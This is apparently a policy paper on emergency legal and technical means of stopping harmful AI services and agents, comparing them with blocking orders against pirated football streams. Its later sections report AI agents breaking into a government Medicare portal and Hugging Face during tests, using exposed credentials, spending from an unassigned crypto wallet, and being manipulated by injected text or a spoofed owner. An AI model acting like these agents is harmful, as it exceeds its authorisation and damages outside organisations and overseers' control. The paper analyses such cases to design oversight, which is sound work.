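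By October Ofcom had found that some pornography on X was visible to accounts whose owners had not proved their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content to finish sooner. Ofcom was then still examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Nearly eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom has announced neither a provisional finding nor an application to a court.

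The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. This met the first condition for interim measures, but none appear to have followed, and Vergnolle was still treating the case as undecided on 3 December. The Commission's earlier case against X suggests how long a decision might take. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over matters such as its blue checkmarks, after a two-year investigation. X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision, and the US government has applied to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

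Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had all blocked and then unblocked Grok by the time Ofcom gave its first detailed progress report, on 3 February.

This does not show that the British and European powers are useless. X announced its changes within days of Ofcom opening its case, and the threat of a fine may have helped to produce them. An application for an urgent order would then have met the objection that the problem was over. Ofcom's explanation is that a fair process takes months. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, quoted by Smith (2026) in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, it listed the duties that slow it down, including gathering robust evidence, respecting human rights law and letting companies respond. But those are the requirements for a final decision, and interim orders exist for cases where the regulator cannot wait for one.

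A better explanation may be that Ofcom had broader powers over X than over the separate Grok service, where a block would have restricted much less lawful speech. Ofcom could have asked a court to block X, but millions of people in Britain use X to discuss things unrelated to Grok, and Ofcom said in February that such blocks were unlikely to be routine because of their effect on free expression. It could not act on the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service. It could only consider whether that service checked users' ages before showing them pornography.

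The Commission had a similar problem of scope. None of X's three published annual reports on the risks of its platform assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough connected that X should have covered it in those reports. If she is right, the Commission could order X to change or suspend Grok without affecting the rest of the platform.

The European Commission can act urgently in cases involving AI services. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms on which rival AI assistants had reached users through WhatsApp, for up to three years while its investigation continues. The order kept AI services available and was based on competition law, because the harm was to rival businesses.

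### American restraining orders

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs emergency orders in US federal courts. To get a temporary restraining order without notice, the applicant must give sworn facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing any efforts to give notice, or why notice should not be required.

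The order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it once for a good reason or the other side agrees to a longer extension. The court must hold a hearing on a longer injunction as soon as possible, ahead of almost all its other work. The other side can also ask the court to lift the order after giving the applicant two days' notice. The applicant normally has to deposit money to cover the losses of anyone wrongly restrained, but the federal government does not.

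None of the football orders in London, Barcelona or Paris seems to have included a deposit like the one under Rule 65. The deposit gives the applicant a reason to check its evidence and gives a wrongly blocked party some money to claim. But Rule 65 is only a procedure, so the applicant still needs a legal claim, and alleging that a model is dangerous is not enough.

Microsoft and the Justice Department have used these orders for over a decade against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled a botnet called Coreflood and send the infected machines a command to stop the malicious program. Coreflood had infected more than two million computers worldwide, and their owners had done nothing wrong. Within about ten days, daily signals from infected machines in the United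 States had fallen by roughly 90%, according to the government. Critics were uneasy that a court had let officials send instructions, even helpful ones, to private computers.

An order under Rule 65 binds the defendants and anyone who helps them after learning of the order, which does not obviously include an innocent hosting company or domain registry. Microsoft's lawyers have therefore also relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders needed to make their other orders effective. In American botnet cases, the Act provides some of the power over intermediaries that Article 8(3) gives European copyright holders.

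Botnet operators, like pirates, can switch to new servers, and courts have taken this into account. In October 2020 a court in Virginia let Microsoft disable the servers behind a botnet called Trickbot and block its operators from renting more. Within two weeks, Microsoft reported that it had taken down 62 of the original 69 servers and 58 of the 59 that the operators had tried to add. Trickbot still recovered in the following months. In another case that year, against a botnet called Necurs, Microsoft worked out how the malware generated new web addresses. It predicted more than six million future addresses, covering 25 months, and reported them to domain registries so the registries could block them in advance.

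The worst mistake came in 2014, when Microsoft got a Nevada court order, without notice to the other side, against No-IP, a company that gives names to computers whose addresses keep changing. Criminals were using some of those names, and Microsoft took control of 22 of No-IP's domains, intending to filter out only the bad traffic. Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the legitimate traffic, and millions of lawful names stopped working, according to No-IP. Microsoft returned the domains within days, and the companies settled. The judge had heard only Microsoft's account of how the filtering would work, much as Arnold had heard only the league's evidence that its blocks would spare lawful traffic.

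### Emergency powers and the American states

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes mostly from abroad. It is therefore better suited to action against a Chinese chatbot than against an American company with mostly American customers. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, subject to the president's veto.

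Judges have reviewed this power quickly when users or companies sued. In 2020 President Trump ordered restrictions on the Chinese apps WeChat and TikTok, and within two months federal judges in California and Washington had halted the first measures before they took effect. WeChat's users brought the California case, and the judge thought they had raised serious questions about free speech. In the TikTok case the judge relied on the Act's exceptions for personal communications and informational material. A chatbot company would probably argue that its chatbot's answers are also informational material, and no court seems to have decided whether they are. By contrast, no court ruled on the export-control letter to Anthropic.

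American states have passed the laws that deal most directly with advanced AI, but none of the three main ones lets an official order a model to be shut down. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

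A state attorney general could still sue under some other law, such as consumer protection, and ask a judge for an injunction. California came closer to a shutdown rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The reporting rules may matter in an emergency anyway, because an official who hears about an incident within a day can at least go to court, while a report after 15 days probably comes too late.

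### Can a judge approve new targets in advance?

None of the AI or online safety laws provides for an order like Arnold's in London, which approved a description of the servers once and let the league add servers that fitted it during matches. The AI Act deals with a named system or model, and the Digital Services Act with a named service. If the operator reopened under another name, the regulator would probably have to show it was the same service or start again.

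The American botnet cases are closer to live blocking orders. In 2016 Microsoft sued a Russian hacking group it called Strontium, which kept registering lookalike websites to steal passwords. The judge in Virginia appointed a special master, someone who decides particular questions on a court's behalf, and Microsoft could take new domains to that person instead of filing a new case. By August 2018 Microsoft had used this approach 12 times in two years and taken down 84 websites.

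This gives more protection than live blocking in Spain, because someone independent reviews the evidence before each group of domains is blocked. It is also much slower, with twelve rounds in two years. A special master on call could presumably answer within the hour, but nobody seems to have tried it at that speed.

These laws do not mention live blocking, but that may matter less than it appears. Section 97A, the law behind the London order, does not mention live blocks or growing lists either, and Arnold worked those out himself. An English judge hearing an urgent application from Ofcom could perhaps write a similar order that extended to a blocked AI service's new addresses, because the Online Safety Act covers access to a service rather than particular IP addresses.

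But a judge can develop the law only when somebody brings a case. The Premier League could apply for a blocking order at any time and had a large financial reason to. Only Ofcom can apply for a restriction order under the Online Safety Act, and only against a service that the Act covers.

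## Where can an AI service or agent be stopped, and what else stops with it?

Sports leagues ask internet providers to block pirate streams because the leagues can rarely reach anyone closer to the pirate before the match ends. An AI service can be stopped at more points, and large companies control most of them. A company that has not released its model's parameters can switch the model off, but nobody can recall a model whose parameters are public. If an agent is emptying a bank account, the quickest way to stop it may be to contact the bank.

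### Two chains

A pirated match passes from the captured feed through the distribution software and the streaming server to the viewer's app. The harm consists of people watching, so cutting the stream at any point ends the harm for everyone further along.

The chain for an AI service is longer than the one for a pirate stream. A developer runs a model on its own computers or a cloud company's. Other businesses have accounts with the developer and build applications, such as a booking system or an agent, that send requests to the model through an access point, usually called an API. An agent also has permissions on other systems. The last link is the internet connection of the person using the application.

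*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that turning off the model may not stop an agent. A model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. A separate program reads the request and sends the email, and that program usually runs on a different company's server. The program may still carry out instructions it received before the developer turned off the model. The company hosting the program can turn it off, but someone can start it again elsewhere.

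The times below are rough estimates that assume the company is willing to act and has someone on duty, except those in the last row, which come from Italy's Piracy Shield and the Philippine block on Grok.

| Link in the AI chain | Closest link in streaming | Who can cut it | How fast | What could carry on | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Captured feed | The developer, if the model is private | Hours | Instructions already issued | Everyone who uses the model |
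| Computers that run it | Streaming server | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes to hours | Copies on other computers | Everyone those computers serve |
| Developer's access point | Distribution software | The developer | Minutes to hours | Programs that switch to another model | Every business that connects through it |
| Customer account | The subscription whose decoder leaks the feed | The developer | Minutes, once it knows which account | The same customer under a new name | That customer's own users |
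| Application | Viewer's app or website | The business that runs it, or its host | Minutes to hours | Other applications that do the same thing | The application's other users |
| Agent's permissions | None | The account's owner, or the bank or other service | Minutes | The agent's work on other services | Anyone who shares the same login |
| User's internet connection | The same | Internet providers | 30 minutes to a day | Agents on remote servers; users with a VPN | Lawful users, and sometimes unrelated sites at the same address |

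Football blocks operate at the point in the last row, which is the weakest place to stop an agent. If an agent runs on a rented server, blocking its owner's connection leaves the agent running, and the owner can no longer see what it does. Blocking was better suited to Grok, but it still could not stop a user abroad from making images of a woman in Manila.

Cutting off an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Perez lists sent messages, placed orders and changed records among the effects that remain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that disconnecting a model is practical and effective when people know where it runs, but warns that this may not halt a process that already involves several systems and organisations.

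Perez also considers stopping AI below the servers, at the specialised processors or the electricity supply. Cutting the power is crude, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators need. Perez reviewed forty laws, policies and standards from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found seven with binding requirements about stopping AI. None of the forty covered the servers, processors or power supply.

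*The Law of Stop* also examines 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and finds that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for agents and physical harms. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentages are approximate. But the pattern is a reason to doubt that a new legal power would do much about agents if nobody has built the means to carry out the order.

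### A closed model: one company, many dependants

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their main models private. An order to the developer can therefore affect every user at once, as it did when Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a government letter in June 2026.

Because the developer handles every request, it can also close one account, turn off one feature or refuse one kind of task. It knows which businesses depend on the model and can write to them.

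A full stop hurts those businesses much as blocking hurts the Spanish shops that share an IP address with a pirate, but the businesses depend on the model itself, so they can't escape by moving to another host. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that if AI becomes part of power grids, communications or the financial system, shutting it down may be impossible without enormous disruption. A business that can fall back on an older model or a competitor's will suffer much less if it has tested the replacement beforehand.

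The same fallback can keep a harmful agent running. Some programs switch automatically to a second developer's model when the first stops responding. This may fix the problem if the first model caused it, but if the fault lies in the program or its owner's instructions, the agent may continue with the second model.

Developers' published policies barely cover stopping a model that is already in use. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that they deal with delaying development or withholding a release. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard goes further by requiring teams to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach all users. None of the four documents requires a developer to build the ability to interrupt a running system. Anthropic's withdrawal shows that a company can have that ability without a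 written policy.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. It has not become law. Suspending a pattern of use is the most promising of these for an emergency because it could spare most customers, though a developer would first have to recognise the pattern reliably.

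### An open-weight model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights, or parameters, of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone can now run the model independently of the company, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

If somebody then discovers a dangerous use of the model, a Chinese authority could order Moonshot to close its service, and Hugging Face could delete the download page. Perez found no law or standard aimed at sites that distribute models, although Hugging Face might well agree to a request. Neither step would affect the copies that people had already downloaded. Universities and ordinary businesses in dozens of countries may hold those copies, with no connection to each other and no duty to tell Moonshot about them.

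Stopping copies of an AI model is harder than chasing a pirate stream. A pirate who moves to a new server is still one operator with one audience, and the match will soon be over. Copies of a model have many operators, and the model remains useful indefinitely.

K3.1 Pro's size makes copies of it easier to stop. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. An ordinary consumer machine can't run it, so most working copies are likely to be in data centres. Many of those will be on rented computers, which the companies renting them out can switch off. This will not hold for smaller open-weight models, some of which run on a laptop.

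Before a company releases a model's weights, it can still make a decision that affects every copy. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot says this reduced the model's hacking skills, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model further.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

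Researchers have proposed using cloud companies much as courts use internet providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the idea and credits Heim and colleagues with the broadest version, in which cloud companies would secure the computers, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies log each customer's use and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone whose identity they had not checked. The model is banking, where US authorities fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 over its customer checks. The fine is evidence that governments can enforce such rules, but also that a large bank could fail to follow them.

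A cloud company knows which customer rents which machine, so it can turn off one customer and leave the others running. The main weakness of stopping a service there is that the company often can't see what the customer is doing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that when customers rent hardware and run their own models, monitoring the content of their work may require better confidential computing, a way of processing data while keeping it hidden from the machine's owner. The paper also mentions the objection that identity checks conflict with privacy rules.

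Cloud companies could look at how much computing a customer uses instead of what the computing is for. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can distinguish AI training from other work when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their activity. A customer refused by one provider can also split the work among several others, perhaps in different countries.

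In an emergency, a cloud company could probably act within minutes if an official named the machine or account, but it would be much less useful for finding either. It would also need a legal duty or a prior agreement to act, since companies that rent out dedicated servers left most pirate streams running when broadcasters only sent them notices.

*Beyond Training* also reports Alexander's more basic objection that capable open-weight models make this approach partly obsolete because people can run them in so many places. The objection is weaker for a model as large as K3.1 Pro, but it applies fully to a good model that fits on one machine.

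### Halting a system whose operator can't or won't

If an operator refuses to stop a system or has lost control of it, the authorities have to find the computers it runs on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing them, for example by IP address, and shutting them off. In the paper's optimistic case, the system runs in a few data centres that are easy to locate.

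A sports league also starts with an IP address, but it gives the address to the viewers' internet providers. With a harmful AI system, the authorities would take it to the data centre that owns the machine. Stopping the machine would work for every country at once and would spare other customers, as long as the address identified a single machine. If the system sat behind a content delivery network (CDN), the CDN would first have to reveal the real server.

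Perez cites two other proposals, which would build the control into the processors. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) suggest chips that need a periodically renewed licence key, and Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe built-in software that would need occasional approval from the manufacturer or a regulator. Such controls could stop a copy of K3.1 Pro in a private data centre even if the owner ignores every order.

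A chip mechanism that requires renewed approval would be a poor emergency tool. It would have to be in the chips before the emergency began, and a processor would keep working until its current approval ran out. Stopping a processor would also stop everything else running on it. Today's export controls only affect who can obtain advanced chips, so they can't be used to switch off chips that a company already has.

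### An agent with a customer's credentials

If a company's agent starts making fraudulent transfers on a Saturday night, the model's developer could close the company's account if someone could identify it, but the agent's program might still carry out transfer instructions it had already received. The cloud provider could turn off the program's server, which would also stop anything else the company ran there.

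The bank can cancel the credentials (the password or digital key) that let the agent use the account. It only has to see that payments on the account are going wrong, which banks have long experience of judging. It doesn't need to know which model the agent uses, where it runs, or whether the cause is a faulty model, a hacked program or a dishonest employee.

Who else loses access depends on how the company set up the agent. If the agent logs in to the company's bank account as the finance director, cancelling the login also locks out the director and may stop payroll. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two better arrangements. An agent can have its own identity, which records its model, provider and version, or a subsidiary identity derived from the user's session. With either, the bank could in principle cut off the agent and leave the director logged in.

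*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a bank or other service should be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds a way to link an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. Only authorised parties need to see the name, for example to take legal action. This link would help a judge decide whom to order to stop.

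*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover only specified tasks, expire after a set time and can't pass from one agent to another. Expiry helps in an emergency because the agent loses access unless somebody renews its credentials, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The time limit on a football block has the opposite effect, restoring access by default.

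*AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving software limited access to an account, confirms that a credential is valid and covers the requested action. It does not stop an attacker from feeding an authorised agent text that leads it to use its powers against the wrong target. If an agent were tricked into making a payment this way, the bank would see a genuine credential and a permitted payment.

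A service also cannot reliably recognise an agent by its behaviour, because the same instruction may lead to different actions each time. No existing test identifies harmful agents as dependably as video fingerprinting identifies pirated matches. Agent identifiers would help, but mainly with operators who choose to use them.

Whoever orders the stop also needs to prove their identity. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match its owner's. An official would do better to contact the bank than to message the agent.

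Withdrawing credentials also doesn't stop an agent that never needed them, or one whose credentials no company can cancel. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had entered four accounts on four outside services with publicly exposed credentials. Replacing those credentials would have shut it out. But Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that on 26 June another OpenAI model, during a test, paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI discovered the purchase in September. Usually no bank can freeze the money in such a wallet or reverse a payment from it.

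### When nobody knows there is anything to stop

Early on 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

During internal training and testing, OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending and had not given it the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords.

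| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
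| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

A faster court would not have helped here, because nobody who could have asked for an order appears to have known about the break-in for about seven weeks afterward. The break-in itself seems to have taken place between about four and five in the morning. An order against ChatGPT would not have stopped the agent anyway, because the agent was an internal system with no customers. The agent also didn't use a private account or password at the portal, so the agency had no credentials to cancel.

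A shorter reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell the agency within 72 hours of recording the incident, the email would have arrived about 26 days earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the incident, because it would have started only then. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past test and training runs, so it seems to have had the relevant records all along.

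The warning was also badly delivered. OpenAI sent it at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The weekend passed before staff began to check whether the weakness was real. European rights holders had much better results against pirate streams when they had agreed in advance with a company how to send and handle notices. A developer and a government could prepare just as easily by exchanging phone numbers for staff who work at weekends.

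Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

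Other cases had similar delays. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 such cases, most of them from May or June, which it had found or disclosed months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. The automated grader did not consistently mark this as a problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that many organizations by 26 September. On the same day, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

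In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe case the company has found. Hugging Face could act at once, without an order or the operator's name, because it was watching its own systems and controlled a point where the attack could be stopped.

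OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. CyberScoop reported that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem being detected, and that the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves the problem. That would be fast enough to limit many incidents, if the monitoring detects them. But the alert goes to OpenAI's staff, so an organisation whose systems an agent has entered would still depend on OpenAI to warn it.

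## What should an emergency order against an AI deployment contain?

A judge can approve the test for blocking pirated football streams before anyone knows which servers will be blocked, and the block ends with the match. An emergency order against an AI deployment, meaning a particular AI service or agent in use, could copy both features. It should not copy the way leagues choose their targets, because a league can compare a stream with its own broadcast, but an official usually has no original to compare an AI agent with. The order would also need protections that most football orders lack, such as a public log and compensation for people who lose access by mistake.

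### Which features carry over

| Feature | Football orders | An AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria approved in advance | A judge approves a description of the servers | Keep, but describe conduct that outsiders can observe |
| A trusted party names targets | The league or its contractor | Change: a public agency names them and an outside expert checks |
| Action at the narrowest effective point | Usually an IP address, at the internet provider | Keep the aim, but start with one account or credential |
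| Automatic expiry | The final whistle, except in Italy | Keep, with a compulsory hearing first |
| Notice | To the hosting company, if anyone | Extend to every customer who loses access |
| A fast way to undo errors | Mostly missing | Add |
| Published log | Mostly missing | Add |
| Independent measurement | Canada only | Add |
| Payment for wrongful stops | Apparently missing | Add |

There is a strong case for setting the criteria for an emergency order in advance. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," writes Lieu (2026), the California congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, in *AI is already too powerful*. He says the US government had to improvise when it acted against Anthropic's models in June, with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

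Writing the criteria is harder. The London test was whether a server's main purpose was piracy, which the league could determine by watching what the server sent out. If the test were whether a model was "dangerous", the official would have to decide everything during the emergency. Criteria that describe conduct would be better, such as "agents that have paid an account on the banks' fraud list since Friday", which a bank clerk could apply. Such criteria will miss harms that nobody foresaw, so a judge also needs to be able to hear unforeseen cases.

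Arnold could leave the choice of servers to the league partly because video fingerprinting is so accurate. Without an equivalent for AI agents, whoever names the targets has to use judgement, which leaves more room for bias. That is a reason to give the job to a public agency. Outsiders can still find the problems, as the league does. The European Commission recommends that hosting companies deal first with notices from "trusted flaggers", reporters whom a national authority has approved. A bank's fraud team or a security company could have the same status with the agency, without any power to have somebody cut off.

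An AI company will often want to help, unlike the host of a pirate stream. It may welcome an order, since its contracts may not allow it to cut off a paying customer without warning. So the order should go first to the operator, then to whoever controls the agent's credentials, then to the cloud company, and to internet providers only when nobody else can act.

Expiry needs the most adjustment. If a football block ends ten minutes early, the league loses some viewers. If an order against an agent ends too early, the agent may go back to emptying accounts, and victims will never recover some of the money. If a model helps people make biological weapons, an early restart could lead to deaths. But an order with no end date leaves lawful users, possibly millions of them, waiting until an official is satisfied, as Anthropic's customers did for nineteen days. A short order with a compulsory hearing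 before it lapses deals with most of this, because somebody has to decide soon whether to allow a restart.

Having to pay for mistakes would probably do less to make officials careful than it would a league, because officials would be spending public money. In an AI emergency, the main benefit of payment is compensating the clinic or shop.

### Why the order has to describe its targets narrowly

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000,000 agent sessions are running on a company's model and that 10 of them are dangerous. The company has a detector that catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. An order to stop everything the detector flags would stop 9 dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.1% of 999,990), so it would interrupt lawful users about 111 times for every dangerous session it stopped.

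Now suppose the order covers only sessions that meet criteria a judge has approved, such as using a certain faulty plug-in and being able to make payments. If 1,000 sessions meet the criteria, including all 10 dangerous ones, the detector still stops 9 of the dangerous sessions but wrongly stops only about one of the 990 harmless ones.

| | Sessions covered | Dangerous sessions stopped | Harmless sessions stopped |
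|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on every session | 1,000,000 | 9 of 10 | About 1,000 |
| Criteria, then detector | 1,000 | 9 of 10 | About 1 |
| Criteria alone | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 990 |

The last row shows, a little surprisingly, that stopping everything that fits the criteria without using a detector does slightly better than running a very accurate detector on everyone. The criteria and the detector each work poorly alone but well together.

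In practice, harmless sessions that share the plug-in and the payment powers probably look more like the dangerous ones, so the detector would wrongly flag more of them. If its false-alarm rate within the group were 5% instead of 0.1%, it would stop about 50 harmless sessions, still a twentieth of the number it would stop without the criteria.

The bigger risk is that the criteria miss some dangerous sessions. If only 6 of the 10 dangerous sessions used the plug-in, the narrow order would stop 5.4 of them on average. Widening it to all million sessions would stop 3.6 more, but it would also stop about 1,000 more harmless sessions, or roughly 280 for each additional dangerous one. That would be worthwhile if one dangerous session could kill people, but not if it could only empty one small account. A judge needs these numbers to decide, so the application should include an estimate of false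 stops.

The harm also depends on what a "stop" does. Making 1,000 agents wait for a person to confirm their next payment is a nuisance, but shutting them down mid-task could do real damage. An order could therefore require confirmation for every agent that fits the description and a full stop only for those the detector also flags.

### What legislators and others have proposed

Two proposals exist as full legal texts. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing. The other is *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), a Labour MP's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

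| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed kind of incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| Smallest target | One account, user or pattern of use | One AI system in a data centre |
| Who hears about it | The company and, as far as practicable, its users | Parliament within seven days |
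| End date | None | None |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | The High Court, in some cases |
| Payment for mistakes | None | The High Court can order compensation |

The American bill is the better of the two at allowing for narrow action. Depending on the rules the Secretary wrote, companies would have to be able to slow a model down, turn off one capability or move dependent services to an earlier version. After an order, they would have to keep the model's parameters and activity records because a court would need them later.

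However, the bill's trigger might not have covered either of the two 2026 events that Lieu cites in arguing for it. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic because officials had learned of a way round a model's safeguards, but the bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and the bill's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being a test when the agents escaped, but it would be simpler to fix the wording.

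In other places the trigger is very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum amount of harm. Many ordinary software faults in agents would qualify.

The bill's review process is also weak. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. No answer within five days counts as a refusal. The company can then go to the appeals court, but the bill gives the company's customers no way to challenge the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

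Sobel's amendment provides a narrow route to compensation. Ministers must tell an operator about its right to go to the High Court when they enforce a shutdown themselves, for example by closing premises, because they believe somebody has disobeyed or is about to. An operator that obeyed at once would get no notice. It could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review, but a scheme should not treat an operator worse for obeying.

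The amendment's best idea is to make data centres rehearse shutdowns. They would have to install what they need to carry one out, set up secure communication channels with the government and hold regular exercises. Football blocking orders don't need separate exercises because they are used every weekend. After a shutdown, data centres could reopen only once they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent a repeat.

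Neither text has become law. Lieu has joined the Democratic leadership in the House and wants the powers passed before the new Congress sits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel telling MPs in June that most people would be surprised to learn that Britain has no such power. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar measure and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

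The British government rejected the idea on 11 September, a week after Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. So Britain seems to be building the power to investigate first.

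The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wants British officials to have emergency powers to compel companies to share information and restrict public access to their models, according to TIME. The information would help officials find out what is going on, which is the hardest part of the first hour.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has adapted the country's four-stage system for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health incidents to cover AI. It suggests adding tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds and countermeasures fixed beforehand. A government could then act before anyone was hurt, which the American bill does not allow. But a capability test measures what a model could do, so an order based on one would stop many people who were doing nothing wrong.

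Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) reports that on 10 June Anthropic also proposed giving the government legal authority to block models that could pose catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Two days later, the government used some of its powers against the company.

### A model order in outline

An order that avoided these gaps could have the following terms.

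1. **Criteria.** A judge approves them once a year, in public. They require serious harm that is under way or likely within hours, evidence linking it to a particular service, agent or software version, and no sign that the operator will stop it in time.
2. **Applicant.** Only one public agency can apply. Anyone can send it evidence, but a company that does so must disclose any commercial interest in the result.
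3. **Decision.** A duty judge hears the agency by telephone, along with the operator if anyone there answers. The application includes an estimate of false stops. If no judge is available within an hour, the agency can act alone for 12 hours.
4. **Steps.** The judge orders the lowest step that would work. The first is to make a person confirm risky actions, followed by suspending credentials or accounts, turning off a feature and finally stopping a model. Stopping a model requires a second judge's agreement and a plan for critical services that depend on it.
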